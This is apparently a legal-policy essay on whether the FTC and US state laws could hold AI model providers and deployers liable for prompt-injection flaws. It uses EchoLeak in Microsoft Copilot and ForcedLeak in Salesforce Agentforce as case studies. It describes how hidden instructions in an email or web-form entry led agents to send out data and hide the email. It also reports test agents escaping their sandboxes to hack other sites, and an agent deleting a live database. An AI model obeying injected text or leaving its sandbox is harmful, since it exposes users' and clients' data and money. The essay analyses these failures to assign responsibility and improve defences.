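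Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a filter for injected instructions, a step that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that allowed pictures only from approved addresses. The researchers got past all three safeguards. Only the filter had to recognize an attack from its wording, while the other two were ordinary software with gaps that Microsoft could close.

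Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found more problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Cybersecurity Dive there was no evidence that anyone had targeted them. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its type, but only the researchers who found it are known to have used it.

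The FTC would therefore struggle to show likely injury, as it did with D-Link. Microsoft had several layers of defence, so it could also distinguish itself from Wyndham, which the FTC accused of having no firewall at critical points.

Microsoft's response time is easier to criticize. Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that it was five months, which he called the "(very) high side." He said this was partly because it took time to involve the right teams and explain the flaw to them. Microsoft had a process for handling such reports, which the FTC said HTC and Nomad lacked, but the process was slow.

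Microsoft would also struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) records that researchers had found a way to steal data from Copilot through prompt injection, a flaw Microsoft had patched by August 2024. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the same kind of attack had already appeared in a dozen products. He warns of it in any system that combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. Microsoft gave Copilot all three. The risk continued after EchoLeak, as Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* reports another Copilot flaw that let an outsider obtain information.

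### A web form in Agentforce

Gruss said in June 2025 that the weakness might also exist in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Less than seven weeks later, the security company Noma reported such a flaw, which it called ForcedLeak, to Salesforce.

Many businesses that use Salesforce have a form on their website where potential customers can leave their details. An attacker could hide instructions in an entry. When an employee later asked Salesforce's Agentforce agent about it, the agent could send customer records to a server the attacker controlled. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* notes that Salesforce's list of approved web addresses included expired ones, which made such theft possible. No theft through the flaw appears to have come to light.

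Noma reported the vulnerability on 28 July, and Salesforce had a fix in place on 8 September. The patches stop agents from sending their output to untrusted addresses, according to Salesforce's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. They do not stop an agent from following injected text. Salesforce's alert, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), describes the control as protecting data "after a successful prompt injection".

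The known changes to Copilot were similar. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft strips certain links and pictures from incoming material and reportedly lets customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. So the deployer of either product could block the theft without waiting for a better model. No model provider could have corrected an expired address on an approved list, which is as ordinary a mistake as HTC's missing permission check.

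### What each company knew and controlled

The FTC would have to identify a practice for each company it charged. For a flaw like EchoLeak, the companies' positions differ as follows.

| | What it knew | What it could change | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | That models follow injected text, and how often its own did so in tests | The model's training, and any filters it runs itself | Mainly what it told deployers in contracts and published test results |
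| Deployer | The general risk, earlier reports of flaws, and exactly what its product could read and send | The agent's access, its outgoing channels, the default settings and the speed of repairs | That the product would protect its customers' data |
| Business customer | Which files it had connected, but little about how the safeguards worked | Whether to use the product, what to connect and some of the settings | To its employees and clients, that it would look after their data |

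The case is strongest against Microsoft, the deployer. Microsoft decided that Copilot could read an email from a stranger and a company's confidential files while answering the same question, and that its answers could load images from the web. It could change either decision for every customer at once.

A deployer also knows about dangers a model provider cannot see. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents and tested agents based on five current models on them. In one incident, a programming agent deleted a company's live database. The researchers recreated this incident as a project whose tests used the live database, so running the tests wiped it.

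When the agents also received a warning that named the danger and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the danger left harm between 83% and 98%. Writing a useful warning requires knowing how the particular system is connected, and the deployer or its customer is usually the one who knows. This evidence applies only indirectly to prompt injection, because 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker.

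Business customers also had some control over Copilot. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* explains that they could label sensitive files or set Copilot to ignore outside email, but that the default settings had very likely left them at risk. Customers could not have known about EchoLeak before June 2025, and they could not inspect or repair Microsoft's filters. It would be unreasonable to blame them for keeping the default settings when Microsoft chose them and knew far more about the danger.

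Salesforce's customers had a little more to do. Salesforce Ben, a trade site, repeated Noma's advice that customers check existing entries for suspicious instructions and clean data from untrusted sources. A customer that ignored this advice and later lost its clients' data to a similar attack would have less of an excuse.

Customers also cannot watch everything their agents do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law and economics of people who act for others, in which those who delegate a task usually protect themselves by monitoring whoever does it. Kolt warns that monitoring may not work for AI agents that operate at unprecedented speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. In EchoLeak, the injected email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would probably have seen nothing wrong except a broken picture.

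### Suppliers who dealt only with businesses

In the mailbox example, the user may have no dealings with the model provider if a separate company deploys the model. Similarly, Microsoft sold Copilot to employers, whose files contained details of employees and clients who had no say in the purchase. The FTC has charged several suppliers that had no direct dealings with the people harmed.

InfoTrax ran websites and ordering systems for multi-level marketing companies. An intruder broke in more than 20 times between 2014 and 2016 and obtained data on more than a million people. According to the FTC, the company noticed only when the intruder created a file so large that a server ran out of space. A call centre set up for one of InfoTrax's clients received over 280 reports of fraud, including 238 of unauthorized card charges.

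FTC's *InfoTrax Systems, L.C. and Mark Rawlins; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2019) describes a complaint based on unfairness alone. The agency alleged that cheap and readily available measures would have addressed each failure. Andrew Smith, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, said that service providers "don't get a pass" just because their clients are businesses (Security Today (2019)). His statement counters the argument that a deployer or model provider owes nothing to people it never dealt with.

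DealerBuilt sold management software to car dealers. A hacker gained access to data on about 12.5 million of the dealers' customers and downloaded the records of about 70,000, according to the FTC's *DealerBuilt/LightYear Dealer Technologies; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2019). The FTC charged the company with unfair security practices and with violating the Safeguards Rule, which requires financial institutions to protect customer information. The complaint therefore did not depend on unfairness alone.

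The dealers also had duties. NADA, the National Automobile Dealers Association, reminded its members that they must choose service providers that can protect customer information and contractually require them to protect it. It recommended the complaint against DealerBuilt as a guide to what to check. Charging DealerBuilt therefore did not release the dealers from their own duties, and the FTC could likewise hold a company responsible if it gave an agent its clients' records without asking about prompt injection.

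The FTC's 2024 case against Blackbaud, which sells software to charities and schools, extended unfairness to a supplier's conduct after an attack. According to WilmerHale (2024), the FTC alleged that Blackbaud waited about two months after detecting a breach before telling its customers. The agency also alleged that the company's first notice was inaccurate and charged this as an unfair practice in itself. Perkins Coie calls this claim novel, along with the claim that Blackbaud kept people's data for years longer than necessary.

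Quick notice of a breach matters especially when the victims deal with the vendor's customer rather than the vendor, since a charity cannot warn its donors about a theft that its supplier has not reported. If an injected email made an office assistant send out a client's records, the deployer might be the only company able to discover it. A deployer that found evidence of the theft would risk an unfairness charge if it told its business customers too late or understated what was taken.

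Ferguson did not take part in the final vote on Blackbaud (FTC, 2024), but the agency brought its case against Illuminate Education in 2025 under his leadership. Illuminate's customers were schools and school districts, and the people affected were more than 10 million students. According to a summary of the complaint on Inside Privacy, hackers used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. Another company had warned Illuminate about numerous weaknesses as early as 2020, and the FTC alleged that Illuminate failed to fix them and was late in telling school districts about the breach. Like clients whose letters are in a law firm's Copilot, the students could not have avoided the injury.

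The FTC's 2025 settlement with the web hosting company GoDaddy concerned a different kind of injury, in which people faced danger from what the company's systems did as well as from the loss of stored data. GoDaddy hosted websites for many small businesses, and the FTC alleged that intruders had got into its hosting systems and exposed visitors to those websites to risks such as being sent to malicious pages. An injected agent that sends fraudulent requests to everyone in a user's address book would create a similar danger.

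All five companies settled, so the cases show only how the FTC reads the law. But its reading is consistent and fits the statute, which requires injury to consumers without saying that they must be the company's own customers. The cases would support a complaint against a deployer in Microsoft's position fairly well. They would give weaker support to a complaint against a model provider, because each supplier stored the data or ran the systems that held it, and none of the complaints charged a company that had only made a component of those systems.

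### Whether a business counts as a consumer

EchoLeak could also have exposed information whose disclosure would hurt only the company, such as a product plan or a contract bid. In that case, the FTC could rely on unfairness only if the company itself counted as a consumer, a word the statute does not define.

The FTC takes a broad view of whose injuries count. Replying to a reader's question on the agency's website, FTC staff said the InfoTrax breaches had injured both "consumers and businesses". In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corporation* (2008), a federal trial judge in Illinois let the agency pursue an unfairness claim over equipment leases signed by small businesses and non-profit groups. But that was before *Loper Bright*, and another court would now have to decide for itself what Congress meant.

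A small firm that buys an AI assistant on standard terms is much like an individual buyer. Another reader asked the FTC how a small company could make sure its suppliers' security was good enough, and staff pointed to the agency's general guidance. Such a firm could follow that guidance and still have no practical way to test Copilot's filters.

A multinational, by contrast, can hire people to attack the product before buying it, negotiate its own terms and sue if the supplier breaks them. Even if a court accepted the multinational as a consumer, the supplier could argue that the company could reasonably have avoided the loss. The FTC would do better to build its case on the employees and clients whose information leaked, as it did with all five suppliers.

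### The model provider's defence

A model provider can argue that it documents the risk of injection and cannot see what each deployer does with its model. Contracts with businesses often restrict what the provider may read or keep, so it may not know how the model is being used. The same model might summarize public news for one company and read confidential mail for another, and an injection that is a nuisance in the first product could cause serious harm in the second. In Copilot's case, Microsoft decided what the product could read, and OpenAI could not have corrected the list of approved addresses.

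Documentation only partly supports this defence. A warning to developers gives the deployer a chance to add safeguards, which reduces the harm the provider should expect from selling the model. But unfairness also depends on whether consumers could have avoided the injury. The user in the mailbox example has never seen the developer documents, so the provider could not treat a warning to the deployer as a warning to her.

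The FTC's best reply is that only the provider can change the model's original training. A deployer that rents a model over the internet can add safeguards around it but can usually do little to make the model itself more resistant to prompt injection. Gruss thought the long-term fix for flaws like EchoLeak could be in either the models or the applications built on them. Models differed widely in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that a provider's choices matter a great deal.

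Better training also protects every deployer's users at once. Suppose 500 companies use a model, and each company's users lose $10,000 a year to injections that the provider could prevent with better training. The training would cost the provider $2 million a year. No single deployer would spend that much to prevent $10,000 in losses. But leaving out the training would cost users $5 million a year, so on these invented figures the provider's decision would meet the third condition for unfairness, that the injury is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

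Some tests are much cheaper. Wang and colleagues estimate that rerunning their rebuilt incidents on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. Most of those incidents don't involve injection, but the estimate shows that checking a new model against known failures can be inexpensive. A provider that skipped such checks would struggle to argue that they cost too much.

The provider's stronger argument is about causation. The FTC would have to show that better training would have prevented the injury, but EchoLeak's email looked like an ordinary business request, so even a more resistant model might have followed it. Closing the outgoing channel would have stopped the theft whatever the model did. For a flaw like EchoLeak, the FTC would therefore have good reason to charge the deployer and not the provider.

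The FTC would have more reason to charge the provider if the provider knew that its model was far more vulnerable to prompt injection than its competitors' and still recommended it for agents with access to mail or money. A provider would also risk liability if it exaggerated its model's resistance to these attacks and deployers repeated the claim to their users. Even Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case accepted that a supplier can be liable for passing a false statement down the supply chain, as Winsted Hosiery did with its labels.

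The FTC would not have to choose between the provider and the deployer or calculate each one's share of the blame. Judge McKeown held in the Qchex case that one violation can have several perpetrators, and an FTC order sets out what each company must do in future. The provider and the deployer can settle by contract who bears the cost. If one company is both, as OpenAI was with Atlas, it cannot claim that it was unable to see the deployment.

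### Models anyone can download

Some providers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These providers cannot monitor how people use the models or repair copies that people have already downloaded. A deployer can also retrain its copy, which may weaken the model's resistance to injection. The deployer is therefore responsible for more than it would be with a rented model, including replacing the model when researchers find a serious weakness.

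The provider still controls the original training and what it tells people about the results. Meta, for example, trained SecAlign to resist injection before releasing it openly.

A provider that publishes a model and never handles anyone's data has little in common with InfoTrax or Illuminate. Unless the provider had made false claims, the FTC would have to argue that releasing the model was unfair because someone might build an unsafe agent with it. That argument would resemble the theory the commissioners rejected when they set aside the Rytr order.

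## The FTC's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC has asked an AI company about prompt injection at least once, in a 2023 demand to OpenAI. Its current investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies began in 2026 and mostly concerns a different kind of failure. Neither inquiry has produced a complaint, but together with the agency's other recent statements, they help predict whether it would call a prompt injection flaw unfair or look for a false claim instead.

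### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

On 13 July 2023, the Washington Post published a leaked civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. Mintz's *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) counts 49 inquiries and 17 classes of documents in it. The agency was investigating whether OpenAI's privacy and security practices were unfair or deceptive, and whether its products put consumers at risk of harm, including reputational harm.

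According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC asked OpenAI for all instances of actual or attempted prompt injection and for its policies on monitoring, preventing and mitigating it. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* (2023) broadly describes prompt injection as an unauthorized attempt to bypass a model's filters, or to make it ignore earlier instructions or do things its developers did not intend. On that reading, the request covered users tricking a chatbot as well as strangers misleading someone else's agent by email.

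In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Senator Ted Cruz objected that this part of the demand required OpenAI to "snitch" on users who had found ways around ChatGPT's filters. His objection concerns direct injection, where the attacker is the vendor's own customer. It is much weaker against a request for records of hostile emails and web pages, which come mostly from outsiders.

The FTC also asked how OpenAI tested and audited plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. It asked how OpenAI supervised the companies that used its technology and whether it stopped them from altering its models in ways that put personal data at risk. ArentFox Schiff took this to mean that the FTC expected AI companies to check on their partners and hold them to contractual terms. If so, a model provider could not simply say that it cannot see what deployers do with its model,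 because the FTC would ask what it had done to find out.

The agency does not appear to have filed a complaint, announced a settlement or published a letter closing the inquiry. ArentFox Schiff notes that many FTC investigations end without a case and that the public rarely learns they existed. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review every investigation begun under the previous administration to make sure none advanced theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The OpenAI inquiry was one of those, but it is not publicly known whether the review ended it.

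OpenAI could not use this silence as a defence, because dropping an investigation does not establish that a company obeyed the law. The FTC could cite the demand to show that OpenAI, and any vendor whose lawyers followed the news, has known since 2023 that the agency treats prompt injection as a data security matter. But a court deciding whether a vendor had fair notice would give a list of questions less weight than the complaints the Third Circuit considered in *Wyndham*, because a vendor cannot tell from the questions how much protection is enough.

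### Ferguson's position on agents

The FTC's public position on agents hardened in September 2026, after OpenAI failed to properly confine hacking agents to their test environment and they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When Ferguson made his remark about blaming the tool, at a Reuters event on 25 September, he also said that Congress did not need to pass new laws yet. He thought describing agents as if they were people helped companies avoid responsibility for results the companies had caused. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) likewise reports that he held human operators accountable.

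Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need permanent logs of who authorized a task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits the company enforced. In the mailbox example, such a log would show that the user asked for one payment and that the agent made another after reading a stranger's email, so the vendor could hardly argue that the user had ordered it.

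Even with the log, there would be two parties to blame, the thief who wrote the email and the vendor that let the agent act on it. The incidents Ferguson was discussing involved no thief, only companies that had deployed their own agents. To apply his position to prompt injection, the FTC would also need the Qchex case's reasoning that a company is responsible for the predictable results of a system it built and controls, even when a criminal exploits it.

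Section 5 suits this purpose better than the laws against hacking. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that those laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that someone "intentionally access" a computer. The unfairness test does not include intent, so the FTC could charge a vendor that never meant its agent to pay the stranger.

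### The demands of October 2026

On 30 September, a senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs over possible dangers to consumers, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed the investigation but declined to say more (Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) adds that the investigation includes METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

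The agency sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. It asked for records of incidents, safeguards and marketing, and for documents on the companies' privacy policies. Curi reported that the agency would later send demands to outside AI organisations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported the agency's confirmation the next day.

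The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and its filing for investors disclosed the inquiry and warned of liability for what its agents do, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). No further step appears to have become public by early December.

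Testimony could matter as much as documents. Qchex's president admitted that he had expected fraud, so the company could hardly claim to be surprised by it. FTC lawyers could ask an AI executive how many users had lost money to injected instructions, or why the company had rejected a confirmation step.

### Agents that left their test environments

The published accounts of the 2026 demands do not mention prompt injection. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the inquiry reportedly focuses on safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes, which are closed environments where a company can test software without letting it affect anything else.

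An agent that leaves its sandbox while carrying out its developer's hacking test may not have read any hostile text. The developer chose the task and failed to contain the agent, and the immediate victim is whoever owns the system it reaches. In the mailbox example, the agent works where the vendor intended, using access the user gave it, but it mistakes a stranger's instructions for the user's. A stronger sandbox would not have stopped the $900 payment, because an agent that pays bills must be able to reach a payment account.

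Cases about test agents also raise different legal problems from cases about prompt injection. The FTC could easily show that a company caused what its own test agents did, but it might struggle to show substantial injury to consumers if the agents broke into a business and took nothing belonging to the public. With prompt injection, a user's loss is easy to identify, and the dispute is about how much responsibility the vendor bears for a theft that someone else planned.

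The 2026 inquiry could still produce evidence about prompt injection. A request for security incidents might cover successful injections, and a request about safeguards might cover payment limits and monitoring. If the documents showed that a company had recorded thefts from users and done nothing, the FTC could open a second line of inquiry without waiting for someone to complain. But if the FTC's complaint covered only sandbox failures, other vendors would learn little from it about how they must protect users from hostile emails.

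### The July 2026 policy statement

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on 1 July 2026, gives AI vendors their best recent argument against liability. It is mainly about companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards ideological goals, including to comply with state laws such as Colorado's. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to address the subject, and the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on the proposal.

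The proposal treats hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limits, differently from deliberate steering. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC as saying that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves" raise Section 5 issues. A vendor could argue that following injected text is the same kind of error, because it also results from a technical limit and the company did not intend it.

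This argument applies only to the model. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) explains that the FTC contrasts technical limits with design decisions. Letting an agent pay a new account without asking the user is a design decision, even if the model's failure to recognize the stranger's email is a technical limit. The FTC could therefore accept that the model's mistake was not a violation and still charge the vendor for not requiring the user's approval.

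The statement also interprets only the ban on deception. It does not apply the unfairness test or exclude injuries to which a technical limit contributed. It has little legal force, since a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance (BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, 2026), and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

Other parts of the proposal would help the FTC in an injection case. The proposal starts from the premise that consumers reasonably expect an AI system to pursue the objectives they give it. Steptoe reports that the agency cites an AI developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without checking the facts more than 90% of the time. The FTC could cite that figure against a vendor that blamed its user for trusting the agent. The vendor would reply that the figure is about answers, and that people may check a $900 payment more carefully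 than a fact about history.

The proposal would also make it harder for vendors to rely on a warning. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a disclosure would have to be more prominent and persistent the more it conflicts with what consumers expect, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough. Users don't expect that an assistant may follow a stranger's instructions, so if the FTC applied the same standard to prompt injection, a vendor would need to show its warning when the user connects an account, and probably again while the agent works.

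A vendor would not risk a charge of secret steering by defending its users against prompt injection. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC does not object to measures that prevent cyberattacks, and those measures should include a filter that makes an agent ignore instructions hidden in a web page.

### Whether this FTC would charge unfairness

The FTC might bring an unfairness claim against an AI vendor over prompt injection. The clearest sign is the unfairness count that commissioners Ferguson and Meador brought against Nomad, and Ferguson's remarks on agents are another. But the two also set aside the Rytr order because the complaint alleged no injury, and the White House has told them to avoid theories that burden AI.

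These signs are less contradictory than they look, because Nomad's users had lost more than $100 million, while nobody had identified a consumer harmed by Rytr. The commissioners also allege injury in their cases against payment processors. They would probably be willing to charge a vendor whose users had lost money because it left out a cheap precaution, but not one whose agent researchers had merely fooled in a demonstration. No public report appears to document a theft from a consumer like the one in the mailbox example, so an unfairness case based on prompt injection alone looks unlikely for now.

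In its comments on the July proposal, the International Center for Law & Economics agrees with the FTC's decision to rely on deception, because an unfairness claim over a chatbot's inaccurate answers would treat speech itself as the injury. The First Amendment protects most speech, including much that is false, so such a claim would probably fail.

That objection has little force against a complaint about an agent's actions. The user in the mailbox example lost $900 because the agent moved her money, not because it expressed an opinion. The objection would be stronger if injected text had only changed what an assistant recommended, as with the hidden text Google found that promotes one business over others. The FTC would then have to show an injury distinct from the words themselves, for example by proving that users paid too much.

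### The president's control of the agency

Any prediction about the FTC now depends partly on the White House, because in practice a commissioner who departs from the president's policy risks losing the job. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while the case continued.

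Both sitting commissioners are Republicans, which weakens one of the checks that Solove and Hartzog relied on when they defended the FTC's settlements. Dissents like those in the Rytr case gave companies an argument against the agency's theory, and a vendor negotiating a settlement today is less likely to get such a dissent.

The administration's attitude to AI companies has also changed quickly. Ferguson, who is leading the investigation, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group President Trump set up. According to Curi, the group announced in October 2026 that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. A year earlier, the White House's main instruction to the FTC on AI had been to avoid burdening innovation.

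Vendors therefore cannot count on the Rytr reversal to protect them, nor can users count on Ferguson's remarks. Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). That concern might persuade a judge to examine the agency's evidence closely, but it would not rebut a well-supported charge. A court would still have to apply the statute's three conditions, whatever the White House wanted.

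### Deception as the easier case

The FTC could avoid much of this difficulty by charging deception. If the deployer in the mailbox example had advertised that its agent "acts only on your instructions", the $900 payment would be strong evidence that the claim was false, and a reasonable buyer would care whether it was true. The FTC would not have to estimate how many thefts a confirmation step would prevent or how much of users' time it would take.

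A deception case would also be familiar to the FTC. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) says the agency's earlier AI work largely concerned false claims about what products could do, such as DoNotPay's advertisements for a "robot lawyer". According to Spencer Fane, an advertisement can deceive by implication or by telling only part of the truth, even if it misleads only a small fraction of buyers, and a company needs evidence for its claims.

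A vendor that advertises its test results risks telling a half-truth. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports near-perfect resistance to injection in OpenAI's own tests, but attackers were much more successful in Gray Swan's. If a deployer advertised a payment agent using only OpenAI's figure, buyers could take it as a prediction of how well the agent would resist real thieves. The FTC's July proposal says that misrepresenting how often a system hallucinates may be deceptive, and the same reasoning would apply to misrepresenting how often it obeys an attacker.

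The system card itself is a less likely target. Few people read one before buying an agent, so the FTC might struggle to show that a misleading figure there affected consumers' choices. It would have a better case if deployers or advertisements repeated the figure. In a comment on the July proposal, a group of state attorneys general (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements about their models. A detailed card can also help the vendor, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding failures that it published.

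Vendors would point to their disclaimers. ICLE quotes OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and notes that under Anthropic's consumer terms, users should not rely on outputs or actions without confirming their accuracy. These warnings weaken any claim that the companies promised perfection. They are a weaker defense when an agent pays bills while its user is asleep, because she cannot confirm a payment that the agent never shows her. A general warning about mistakes also does not disclose that a stranger can give the agent instructions.

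The FTC could also base a deception case on the commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House on 29 September 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls them a self-regulatory accord, and Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC can enforce such commitments. Breaking one would not automatically violate Section 5, because the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers and mattered to them. A promise about internal governance might not affect anyone's choice of email assistant, but a company that falsely advertised its agent as meeting the accord's standards would be vulnerable to a deception claim.

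Deception cases can also force changes to a product. D-Link's settlement required the company to test its software, even though a judge had dismissed the unfairness count. But if a vendor loses only on deception, its simplest response is to stop making the deceptive claim. It might then sell the same agent with a modest description and no confirmation step.

Deception also fits poorly when the victim never dealt with the vendor. Suppose the agent forwards a client's tax return from the user's mailbox. The client saw no advertisement and relied on no promise. The FTC would have to prove unfairness in her case, and also in the case of users whose vendor had described the agent honestly. Where it could, the FTC would probably charge both deception and unfairness, as it did with Nomad.

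## State consumer protection suits and who gets paid

Even if the FTC proved that a vendor had violated Section 5, the user in the mailbox example might never get her $900 back. She cannot sue under the FTC Act herself, and the FTC has little power to make a company repay her. State laws are often more useful to her because many let consumers sue and some define unfairness more broadly than Congress did.

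### What the FTC can make a vendor pay

For decades the FTC recovered money for consumers by suing in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which mentions only injunctions. In one such case, a judge ordered Scott Tucker and the payday lenders he controlled to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that section 13(b) lets a court stop a practice but not order repayment. Under that section, a court could order the deployer in the mailbox example to add a confirmation step, but not to pay the user.

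Section 19 of the FTC Act allows refunds and damages. The FTC can use it when a company breaks one of the agency's rules against a particular unfair or deceptive practice, but the agency has no such rule on prompt injection. Without one, it must first win a final order in its own tribunal and then persuade a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". A vendor that left out a confirmation step to make its agent faster was probably careless rather than dishonest. The FTC would have a better chance against a vendor that kept telling users its agent was safe while knowing that thieves were robbing them, but those facts would also support a deception charge.

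A vendor that violates a final FTC order faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, the maximum the FTC set in January 2025. A vendor that had agreed to confirm payments to new accounts and then skipped 1,000 confirmations could in theory owe about $53 million. The penalties would go to the US Treasury, not to the users.

The FTC can also negotiate refunds in a settlement, as it did when Nomad agreed to return the assets it had recovered. Since *AMG*, though, companies have had less reason to offer money that a court might not be able to order. The agency can partly make up for this by suing jointly with states, whose own laws may authorize repayment. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Archived News* lists several joint cases from autumn 2026, including a $63 million settlement that the FTC, Nebraska and 16 other states reached with Family Dollar.

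### Unfairness in four states

Many states passed their consumer protection statutes while the FTC still judged unfairness by three factors from 1964: public policy, ethics and consumer injury. Lawyers call these factors the cigarette rule because the agency announced them alongside a rule on cigarette advertising. Courts in Massachusetts and Illinois still use them. Iowa's definition of unfairness is close to the current federal one, and California's courts have not settled on a single test for consumer cases.

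| | Test for an unfair practice | What a user can recover |
|---|---|---|
| California | Courts variously weigh the harm against the practice's usefulness, look for a conflict with a policy in a specific law, or apply the federal conditions | Money the company obtained from her, and an injunction, but no damages |
| Massachusetts | The cigarette rule | Her loss or $25, whichever is greater, doubled or tripled for a knowing violation, plus lawyers' fees |
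| Illinois | The cigarette rule, under which a strong case on one factor can be enough | Her loss, and possibly punitive damages and lawyers' fees |
| Iowa | Substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh | Her loss, and up to three times that amount on top for wilful disregard of her rights |

A vendor could pass the federal test and still lose under the cigarette rule. If a user turned off payment confirmations after a clear warning, the vendor would have a strong defence under Section 5. Massachusetts law, however, does not separately require that the injury be unavoidable. If the vendor knew that thieves were targeting users who had turned off confirmations, and kept urging people to turn them off because that made the agent more popular, a court there could call its conduct unscrupulous despite the warning.

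Illinois would be harder for her because its courts often apply the federal conditions to the injury factor, so she would have to rely on public policy or the vendor's ethics. In *Robinson v. Toyota Motor Credit Corp.* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected an unfairness claim over charges in car leases, partly because the customers could have leased elsewhere. An AI vendor with many competitors could make the same argument, but the argument would be weak if the competitors' agents were no safer or if users could not compare them.

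Massachusetts also gives the FTC's settlements more influence than they have in federal court, because under its statute judges are to be guided by the agency's interpretations of Section 5. After hackers stole card data from the retailer TJX, banks sued the company in Massachusetts for unfair security practices. In 2009, the federal appeals court for the region let that claim proceed, using FTC complaints and consent orders as guidance even though they were not binding. A user suing in Massachusetts could likewise cite the FTC's complaint against Nomad to argue that poor monitoring is unfair.

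California's remedies are the worst fit for the mailbox example. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff can recover only money or property that the defendant obtained from her. The thief has the user's $900, so the vendor has nothing to return to her except perhaps her subscription fee. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages, but only for listed practices, many of which are false claims about a product. She would therefore need to find something misleading in the vendor's advertising.

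### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The allegations include giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to kill themselves, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The published accounts of the suits do not mention prompt injection.

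Arizona's complaint separates unfairness from deception most clearly. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by designing a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and by offering unreliable medical, legal and accounting advice. It alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by making false statements about safety and hiding design features that made users dependent on the chatbot. Arizona also cites the test agents that escaped their sandboxes and hacked other companies, but this part of the case, the closest to agent security, relies on deception rather than unfairness because OpenAI allegedly hid those incidents from consumers.

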